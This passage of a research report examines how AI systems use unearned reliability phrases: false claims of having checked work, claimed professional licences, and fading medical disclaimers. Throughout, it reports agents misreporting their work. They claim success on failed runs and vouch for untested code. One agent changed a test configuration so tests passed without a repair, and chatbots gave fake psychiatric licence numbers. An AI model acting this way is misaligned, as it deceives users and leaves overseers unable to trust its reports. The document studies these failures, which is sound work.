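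| Study | Reports or runs examined | False or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | 162 (37%) had at least one such claim |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 1,730 failed runs | 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed runs with a stated outcome | 1,425 (76%) gave it as success |
| *AgentSWE*, modified agents | 33 runs that delivered an agent | 13 (39%) had at least one contradicted claim |

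These figures cover false reports about any kind of work, including actions ("Your refund has been processed") as well as checks. The rates for claims of checking alone could be higher or lower.

The percentages also measure different things. The 37% in the first row is a share of reports, and a report with ten claims has more chances to contain a false one than a report with two. Judging by the study's accuracy figures for its automatic detector, about a fifth of the claims with a clear verdict were false or unsupported. These were concentrated in a minority of reports, with three or more in 57 of the 435. The reports came from developers who had chosen to publish their sessions, and Yang and colleagues don't present 37% as an estimate for coding agents in general.

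Both of Advani's figures are shares of failures, but a user who reads "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed. In tau2-bench, 8,146 of the 9,876 runs (82%) succeeded. If all of those runs ended with a claim of success, 93% of such claims were true, and the multiplier in the earlier odds calculation is about 2.8. In AppWorld, where agents claimed success in 76% of the failures that had a stated outcome, the multiplier could be no more than about 1.3. The AppWorld runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of task makes claims of success less reliable.

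Within tau2-bench, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. In telecom, a simulated customer could independently check the result, for example on their own phone. Advani suggests that this kind of check may discourage false claims, though a single set of tasks isn't enough to separate its effect from that of other features of telecom work. Reasoning did not prevent false claims. The reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success claims of any model in tau2-bench, at 79%.

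Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared the coding agents' final reports with the records and found nine that the records contradicted, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The edit at step 4 in the example above has the same fault.

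### Reports from agents that cannot finish

Accurate reporting is hardest for an agent when it can't complete the task. Chen and colleagues took 102 software repair tasks and introduced twelve kinds of fault, such as uneditable files or unreadable tests. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

Six of the faults left the agent unable to finish without outside help. When agents could end a run only by declaring the task complete, 51% of the runs with these faults ended with an honest "no" in the verification field. Another 34% continued until they hit a limit, nearly always the 80-step limit. The other 15% or so must have ended with a "yes" or a blank field. A "yes" wasn't necessarily false, because some agents had found another way to test their work, such as using a substitute for a missing software package.

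Giving the agent the option to hand the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that hit a limit to 7%. The handover notes nearly always described the obstacle in full, but an AI judge found that 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, which includes what it had and hadn't verified. An engineer who takes over with an incomplete note may have to repeat tests the agent has already run.

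The study can't show how often a "yes" was false. Across the faults that didn't clear on their own and an unmodified version of the tasks, agents answered "yes" 5,674 times. An audit found support for 37 of these answers and contradicted 17, which left 5,620 unresolved. The share of false answers therefore has these limits:

- Lowest possible: 17 ÷ 5,674, or 0.3%
- Highest possible: (17 + 5,620) ÷ 5,674, or 99.35%

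Of the 54 answers with a verdict, 31% were false, but these 54 are less than 1% of the total, and Chen and colleagues don't treat them as representative.

A passing test may also not show that the original code works if the agent has changed which code the test runs. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash couldn't edit the faulty code, so it changed a test configuration file to load replacement code instead. Tests could then pass without any repair to the original. A reader would need the full list of edits to discover this, because a log entry that recorded only "tests passed" would appear to support a claim that the code was fixed.

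### How users respond

The experiments in earlier sections varied certainty phrases, hedges and sources. None compared an answer that included "I tested this" with the same answer without it, so they can't show how much a checking claim changes users' reliance on the answer. Such a claim could have a larger effect than "I'm certain", because users who believe it have less reason to check the answer themselves. This is still a guess, which an experiment could test by giving developers the same code with and without the claim and recording how many run the tests.

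The conversation records show what happened after users caught false reports. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Part of that difference may be annoyance that the software still didn't work, which users would have felt even if the report had been honest.

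All these cases began with a user challenging the agent, so they can't show how many users believed a false report. Some of the challenges were simple. One user asked how a list of six pending tasks had grown to 14, and the agent counted again and found ten. Others came only after the user had acted on the claim by restarting a server or rebuilding the program, and got the same error.

AI models that judge other models' work are better studied, and confident reports sway them. Advani had five models read records of tau2-bench runs and decide whether the agent had completed the task. They rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale when the record contained phrases asserting success, whatever the real outcome. Even with the full task specification, the best judge separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. People may respond differently, particularly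 if they can try the result for themselves.

### What a log can settle

Of the four kinds of reliability phrase, claims to have checked an answer are the easiest to audit if the auditor has a complete log. For "I ran all the tests", the auditor only needs to find the command, confirm that it covered every test, read the result, and check that the agent changed nothing afterwards.

Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a set of reports with their logs and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. When instructed to check each claim according to its type, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share some of the model's errors. Advani's judges did much worse, but they were different models, and deciding whether a whole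 job succeeded is harder than comparing one sentence with a log.

Logs are less useful for checking broad conclusions, such as "the server now starts normally", than single events, such as "I ran the tests", because a broad conclusion depends on conditions that the agent may never have tried. Even with the original records, Yang and colleagues couldn't determine what was wrong with 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that coding tools attach evidence to each claim, such as the command that the agent ran or a list of its changes. A reader could then see that the only evidence for "All clean" was a single line about 236 files.

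Without a log, claims to have checked an answer are the hardest to audit. A reader who doubts a claim about a source can look for the source, but nobody outside the system can look up whether a chatbot searched the web. Some checks may leave no tool call even when they happened. If a chatbot adds up a household budget and writes "I double-checked the total", it may have repeated the sum in reasoning that the user can't see, or it may have only written the sentence. The user can add up the figures again to see whether the total is right, but this won't show whether the model checked it.

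## Claims of expertise and professional standing

No one needs a log to check a chatbot's claim "I'm a licensed psychiatrist", because no language model holds a licence. But it can be unclear whether the sentence is a statement of fact or part of a role-play.

### Licences, assigned roles and manner

A model may claim a qualification, play an expert because someone told it to, or write the way experts do. When a model plays an expert, it matters who assigned the role. A user can ask for it in the conversation, or an operator (a company that builds a product on the model) can put it in the system prompt, which contains instructions that users usually can't see.

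| Situation | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model claims a qualification in an ordinary conversation | "I'm a board-certified dermatologist" | False statement |
| The operator assigns a role without telling the user | "Dr Lee" on a clinic's website describes years of hospital work | False statement, caused by the operator |
| The user asks for the role | "As your cardiologist, I'd cut down on salt" | Role-play that the user has agreed to |
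| The model adopts a professional's manner | "The differential includes eczema and psoriasis" | No claim to a qualification |

Agreeing to a role-play doesn't mean agreeing to every false statement made in it. If a user asks an AI model to play a cardiologist and later writes "Wait, are you really a doctor?", they are asking about the real world, and "yes" would be a false answer.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a state investigator's conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where people create characters and chat with them. He searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, and later asked whether Emilie had a licence in Pennsylvania. The chatbot replied that it did and gave the number PS306189,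 which isn't a valid medical licence number in the state.

The investigator had chosen a character with a fictional job, so Emilie's account of medical school in London could be read as part of the story. But he asked about a licence in his actual home state, and a licence number looks like something a patient could check. Emilie had had about 45,500 interactions with users by mid-April 2026, but the petition doesn't establish how many of those users believed they were talking to a psychiatrist.

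White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that chatbots posing as doctors on five companion and role-play sites other than Character.AI also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. If a site had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by writing a description, so the user chose some of these roles.

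### How assigned roles change what models disclose

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether models disclose that they are AI when a system prompt assigns them a professional role. Sixteen open models each played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. Diep asked them how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were, but not whether they were AI. An answer counted as disclosure if the model acknowledged being an AI in any way, such as by mentioning its training.

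The models disclosed that they were AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no professional role, but in 36.2% when they were given one. On the first question, the rate was 35.4% for the financial adviser and 3.8% for the neurosurgeon. The neurosurgeon prompt also described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience, so the difference may come from the biography as much as the profession. Some models claimed to have a medical degree and a surgical residency, but an answer without disclosure didn't necessarily include an invented career.

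Diep then changed the wording of the neurosurgeon prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Answers that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" replaces "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |

Disclosure was less common when the prompt called the role a role-play. This is a problem when an operator writes the prompt, because the user may not know that the surgeon is fictional, even though the model has that information. The specific instruction about the model's nature worked much better than the general one about honesty, but not for every model. It raised disclosure by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 16 models and lowered it by 8 points in the worst case.

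### Expert roles and accuracy

An assigned role might still be useful if it made answers more accurate. In May 2026, Xiao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, using 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a general role such as "You are an expert economist", and with detailed roles that software picked to suit the question. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

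| Role in the prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Detailed role, picked by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 |
| Detailed role, picked by a model from a shortlist | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The roles made answers seem more expert and less clear, but no more accurate. On medical questions, answers given with a role picked from a shortlist scored higher overall than answers given with no role (4.46 against 4.39). The overall score averages accuracy with qualities such as depth and safety, so the difference doesn't show that the medical answers were more often right.

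In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason studied six open models and found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In a separate open-ended task, Mistral 7B correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert. Expert roles did improve scores on tasks that depended more on tone and format, such as drafting an email. Hu and colleagues suggest that the description pushes a model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

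Both 2026 tests used small or older models, so the effect could differ in the strongest current ones. Even if a role improved accuracy, it wouldn't help users tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. An operator assigns the role before any question arrives, so "as a cardiologist" can appear equally often in right and wrong answers, which gives the phrase a multiplier of 1 in the earlier odds calculation.

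A claim of expertise could even be a slight reason to doubt an answer. Suppose a user gets half of their answers from a plain chatbot that is right 71.6% of the time, and half from the same model presented as an expert, which is right 68.0% of the time. Seeing the expert label then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 0.92.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" is the opposite of an expertise claim. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models included such disclaimers. They asked every model each of 500 medical questions three times, using questions that people had searched for online. They counted only explicit statements about the model's own status or limits, so "please see your doctor" didn't qualify.

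Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and rates sometimes differed greatly between models from the same year. In 2024, the rate was 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

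The study's figures for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for individual models don't match the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of mammograms and skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models gives about 10%, which is a smaller fall than the study reports.

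Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" describes the model's status, so it remains true however accurate the model becomes. The correlation would be partly reassuring if disclaimers expressed doubt about the answer instead.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger audit limited to mental health. The researchers wrote 19 cases in the voices of a clinician, a relative and a patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. About 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer, and 85% recommended seeing a professional. The 85% may be too high, because in a sample of answers, the model that classified them found such advice in 85%, while human coders found it in 74%.

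The two studies used different models, questions and ways of counting, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have returned since 2025. It is also a poor guide to any one model, because 21 of the 41 models included disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers. Qwen 3.5 Plus included them in 91% and produced about a fifth of the audit's disclaimers. The table shows how some of the models answered questions written in a patient's voice.

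| Model | "Not a doctor" disclaimer | Advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 94% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |

Answers from most recent models therefore refer patients to a professional without a disclaimer that the model isn't one. The decline in disclaimers may matter less than it appears to, because omitting one isn't a claim to be a doctor, most people who open ChatGPT know it is a machine, and the general warning in Greussing and colleagues' experiment had little effect on what readers believed. A disclaimer is more useful when the product seems to be a human expert, as a chatbot called "Dr Lee" on a clinic's website would.

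### Titles and credibility

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles but attributed them to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The articles changed more opinions when the source seemed trustworthy, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

A professional title can have a similar effect online. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed 180 people medical posts in the style of the social network X. Posts gained more credibility when the sender's display name included "Dr." or "MD" than when it had no title, and the two titles had about the same effect. Neither a link to a scientific source nor a relevant medical background in the sender's profile had a significant effect.

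Li and colleagues express the size of the effect as a weight w, the share of the distance to full trust that a reader moves after seeing the post:

New trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w

The average weight was 0.183 for senders with "Dr." and 0.003 for those without a title. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reader starting at the average of 0.54 would move to about 0.62 after a post from a sender with "Dr." and barely move after one from an untitled sender. The title accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people's ratings changed.

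This experiment concerned human senders, and a reader could reasonably believe the "Dr." on a person's account. The result probably applies best to chatbots that users mistake for people. Users who know they are talking to a machine might ignore the title, or take it to mean that the company trained the system on medical material or had doctors check it. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it measured credibility rather than whether anyone followed the advice.

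*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a claim of expertise from a chatbot that users knew was a machine. In the study, 234 people described personal problems to the chatbot. Before giving advice, it displayed five seconds of "thinking" that promised expert guidance and evidence-based strategies, "thinking" that promised emotional support, or nothing. The advice was generated with the same prompt in all three groups, and the prompt included none of the displayed text, so nothing made the advice more expert in the group that was promised expertise.

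Scores for understanding and trust averaged 71.6 out of 100 with the expert text, 65.4 with emotional text and 61.7 with no text. The difference between the expert text and no text was significant, but part of it may have come from seeing any "thinking" at all, since emotional text also scored higher than no text. Only one of the four questions behind the score was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the user. Ratings of competence didn't differ significantly. One participant in the expert group wrote that the text "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the chatbot had consulted none.

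A professional manner may be enough to raise trust. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased trust in a chatbot. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot might be inaccurate didn't reduce that trust. Neither this experiment nor the one by Cox and colleagues had a chatbot falsely claim a licence, so they don't show how much "I'm a licensed doctor" would increase trust in an answer that already sounds like a doctor's.

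### California's law on implied health licences

California restricts the words and letters that unlicensed people can use to suggest that they belong to a health profession. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved that October, lets the state's licensing boards enforce those restrictions against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice or care. Boards can seek court orders, and each use of a prohibited phrase is a separate violation.

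The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), the bill's author, said the bill aims to distinguish clearly between a member of a patient's care team and an automated chatbot. "I'm a licensed nurse" plainly falls within the law, and so does an operator's "Dr Lee" if the name implies a licensed human. Tone alone probably doesn't, because the law covers terms, letters and phrases. Role-play is less clear. The law has no exception for roles that users request, but a company could argue that a chatbot doesn't imply a real cardiologist is involved when the user asked it to play one. The law covers only health professions, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer or an accountant.

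### Court cases

Pennsylvania is relying on an older law against practising medicine without a licence. In a petition filed on 1 May 2026, its Department of State argues that Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, broke this law by letting a character called Emilie present itself as a licensed doctor in conversations with the public. The state medical board can ask for an injunction without showing that anyone was harmed, so it doesn't need to prove that a user believed Emilie, which would be difficult on a site built for fiction.

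Several private lawsuits instead allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine, which it could do without claiming a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He also wants OpenAI's health product suspended until independent auditors consider it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor".

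According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, Winters also alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers "faded" as he continued to use it. Neither disclaimer study can test that allegation, because both examined answers to single messages and would not detect disclaimers disappearing later in a conversation.

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Character.AI had settled several cases and was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Some states have gone further than California's rules on wording. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A chatbot can violate a ban that covers the service itself even if every message begins with "I'm not a therapist".

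## Whether users learn to discount unearned phrases

Courts and licensing boards deal with only a few false claims. Between people, the usual penalty for overclaiming is a loss of reputation. A plumber who says "I'm certain it's the valve" and turns out to be wrong will find the customer harder to convince next time. If users treated chatbots the same way, they would gradually learn to discount unearned phrases.

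### How overclaiming costs a speaker

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that errors damage the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of unsure ones. In one of their two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read a version of a court transcript about a campus theft. They found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one, but less credible if the witness had made an error about when the thief left the room.

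In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the unsure one. The error was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness's certainty was a poor guide to accuracy.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain this penalty as a consequence of commitment. On their account, a speaker who sounds sure accepts a larger loss if the message proves wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe the message. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person. They were more likely to follow the confident person, but trusted that person less than the unconfident one once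 the advice proved wrong.

The researchers also found that when advice failed, advisers whom people had followed for their confidence lost more trust than those followed for their competence. This may matter for chatbots, because players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game relied on plain statements almost as often as on statements with certainty phrases. If users follow a chatbot because they think it is competent, it may lose little trust when it says "I'm certain" and is wrong.

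### Cheap talk

In game theory, a message is cheap talk if it takes no effort or money to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take. But if an adviser gains whenever a client agrees, the adviser has a reason to say "I'm certain" every time, and a client who realises this should ignore the phrase.

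The risk to an adviser's reputation gives the phrase a cost. Suppose that "I'm certain" brings the adviser a gain g through extra reliance, that the adviser loses L if the client discovers a confident error, and that clients discover a fraction q of such errors. If the answer has probability p of being right, using the phrase pays when:

g > (1 − p) × q × L

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, the phrase pays in these cases:

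- If clients discover every error, only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right
- If they discover half, when it is more than 80% likely to be right
- If they discover one in ten, whenever the answer has any chance of being right

In the last case, clients punish the errors they find just as severely, but they rarely find any. An adviser who thinks only of the gain will therefore put the phrase on nearly every answer, right or wrong. The phrase is then almost no evidence that an answer is correct, so its multiplier in the earlier odds calculation falls to about 1.

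A chatbot has no fee or career to lose. If users leave, the company bears the loss, which affects the chatbot's wording only if the company changes the chatbot. However, users can check some reliability phrases, such as a claim about sources that comes with a link, though they seldom open the links.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much discovering an adviser's errors affects the adviser's credibility. They had 184 people estimate strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. The adviser was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confident advisers who were wrong received low credibility ratings.

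In a second experiment, feedback was missing or cost money, and confident advisers influenced people whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying data on an adviser's performance when the adviser was more confident. In the formula above, a stronger phrase would then lower q, which can keep users from discovering that the phrase is unearned. In a related study of witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that this happens because people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match.

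### AI advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, to test whether people learn to discount an unreliable AI. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

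The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. To give it a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

| Final question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
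|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from an experiment with 420 students, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%).

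Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Many therefore relied on a source they distrusted. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct.

The 67% of participants who switched gave up a correct answer after an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. The adviser's final answer in that experiment was always wrong, and participants had begun with an average confidence of 95% in the right one. They had learned from feedback how reliable the adviser had been, but not whether its next answer was right.

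Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than growing with good advice. People did rely heavily on the advisers from the first conversation, but confirmed successes probably raised trust too. In the experiment with random assignment, people followed the adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, that gap is about three times its standard error.

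Participants who saw only the assistant's answer, with no argument, showed the same kind of learning. With feedback, 25% followed the answer if the assistant had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People were much harder to persuade with a bare answer than with a conversation, but they still needed feedback to learn which source to ignore.

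### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All participants received feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

| Final conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time |
|---|---|---|
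| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A perfect record helped GPT-5 but had no significant effect for human advisers. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed correctly. Human advisers may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

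The persuasiveness of an answer is only weak evidence that it is true, so it is a poor substitute for feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and found that language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Being persuaded therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.14 (81 ÷ 71), which would raise a probability of 60% to 63%.

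The advantage also grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% sure to 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Users probably consult chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where the advantage nearly disappears. Confidence was also an unreliable defence, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

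Even when participants resisted false claims, they didn't become warier of the adviser. Participants without feedback rejected many of its false answers in the early conversations, then followed it as often as before in the last one. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants with feedback knew it was unreliable but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

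These experiments varied the adviser's record rather than its wording, so they test whether people learn to discount a source, not phrases such as "I'm certain" or "studies show". Among the kinds of wording the researchers looked for, appeals to authority appeared in 6% of conversations and were associated with lower odds of persuasion (0.56 times as high). This association was no longer significant after adjusting for other features of the conversation, but flattery still predicted persuasion, with odds 1.83 times as high. Neither result establishes a cause, since an adviser may flatter someone who already seems to agree.

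### Confident errors in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did vary stated confidence, although it used percentages instead of words. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. For each answer, they decided whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could judge the answers only by the scores and the AI's record.

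In the control group, the AI's confidence scores were a good guide throughout. Another group saw ten answers like these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. People were betting on their own reading of the AI, so the smaller bets suggest that they had less faith in its confidence scores, which is the kind of discounting that reputation is supposed to produce.

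Participants kept discounting the confidence scores after the five errors, even though the scores were again as informative as before. They earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents. Zhou and colleagues, whose game used words instead of scores, also found that a few misleading certainty phrases did lasting damage.

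One confident error lowered later bets by 0.5 cents, which could be due to chance, while three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. Mistrust also spread between topics. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users can therefore learn quickly that an AI's stated confidence is unreliable, but conditions in this experiment were ideal for learning, because users saw clearly whether each answer was right within seconds.

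### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy, so people may have had little reason to resist the adviser. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, added such payments in some of their five experiments (3,132 participants in total). They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

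In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, they declined 36% and 6%. Across the groups not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI advice was available. Confidence, where measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Some people who would have been right without the advice must have given a wrong answer with it, so the advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge.

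Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the experiment that reminded them of these payments at every question, those with access to the AI consulted it 4.53 times in six questions on average, compared with 5.27 for people who had the AI but not the payments. They also declined more questions, but only 8%, compared with 41% for people who had the same payments and no AI.

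With the AI, people answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions. Without it, they got 27% right and about 32% wrong, and lost an average of 3 cents. When the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, people who were not paid for accuracy declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues show that an available answer can stop people from admitting ignorance. Someone who feels 76% sure has little reason to look for the error that would reveal an unreliable source. But the researchers picked questions that the model would fail, so their results don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Several newer models answered most of the questions correctly at least some of the time. The researchers also didn't vary the wording of the advice.

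### Which questions give timely feedback

According to Jones and colleagues, users outside the laboratory may not learn from bad advice because the outcome comes late, has several possible causes, or never comes. The table also includes questions whose answers users can check immediately.

| Feedback | Examples | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and clear | A spreadsheet formula, a command that either runs or fails | Whether this answer was right |
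| Late | Investments, diet, career choices | Whether it was right, perhaps years after reading the phrase |
| Unclear | A job application, a business decision | The outcome, but not whether the advice caused it |
| None | Many historical, political and personal questions | Nothing about whether it was right |

Users who quickly find out whether an answer works still can't always tell whether a phrase like "I tested this" was earned. If a command fails, the chatbot may have tested it under different conditions. If the command works, the user has no reason to doubt the claim, even if the chatbot never ran a test.

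Users need repeated feedback to learn to discount certainty phrases, because one error is weak evidence of how often answers with those phrases are wrong. Suppose a user reads 30 answers marked "I'm certain", each with a 70% chance of being right, and finds out whether three of them are right. About nine of the 30 will be wrong, but the user has a 34% chance (0.7³) of finding no errors.

Users might still apply what they learn from questions they can check to questions they can't. The spread of mistrust between mathematics and trivia suggests that a programmer who catches a chatbot making confident errors in code could become warier of its medical advice. That wariness would be a crude guide, because the accuracy of the same phrase varies so much between subjects. A programmer who found that the chatbot's code always ran might instead trust it when it says "I'm certain" about a drug dose.

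## Why training produces reliability phrases

Users seldom discover unearned reliability phrases and so do little to discourage them, which means a model's use of these phrases depends mostly on its training. Models learn the wording in pretraining, the first stage of training, from text such as reports by doctors who examined the patient and programmers who ran the tests. A model can learn to write "all tests pass" from such reports without running any tests itself.

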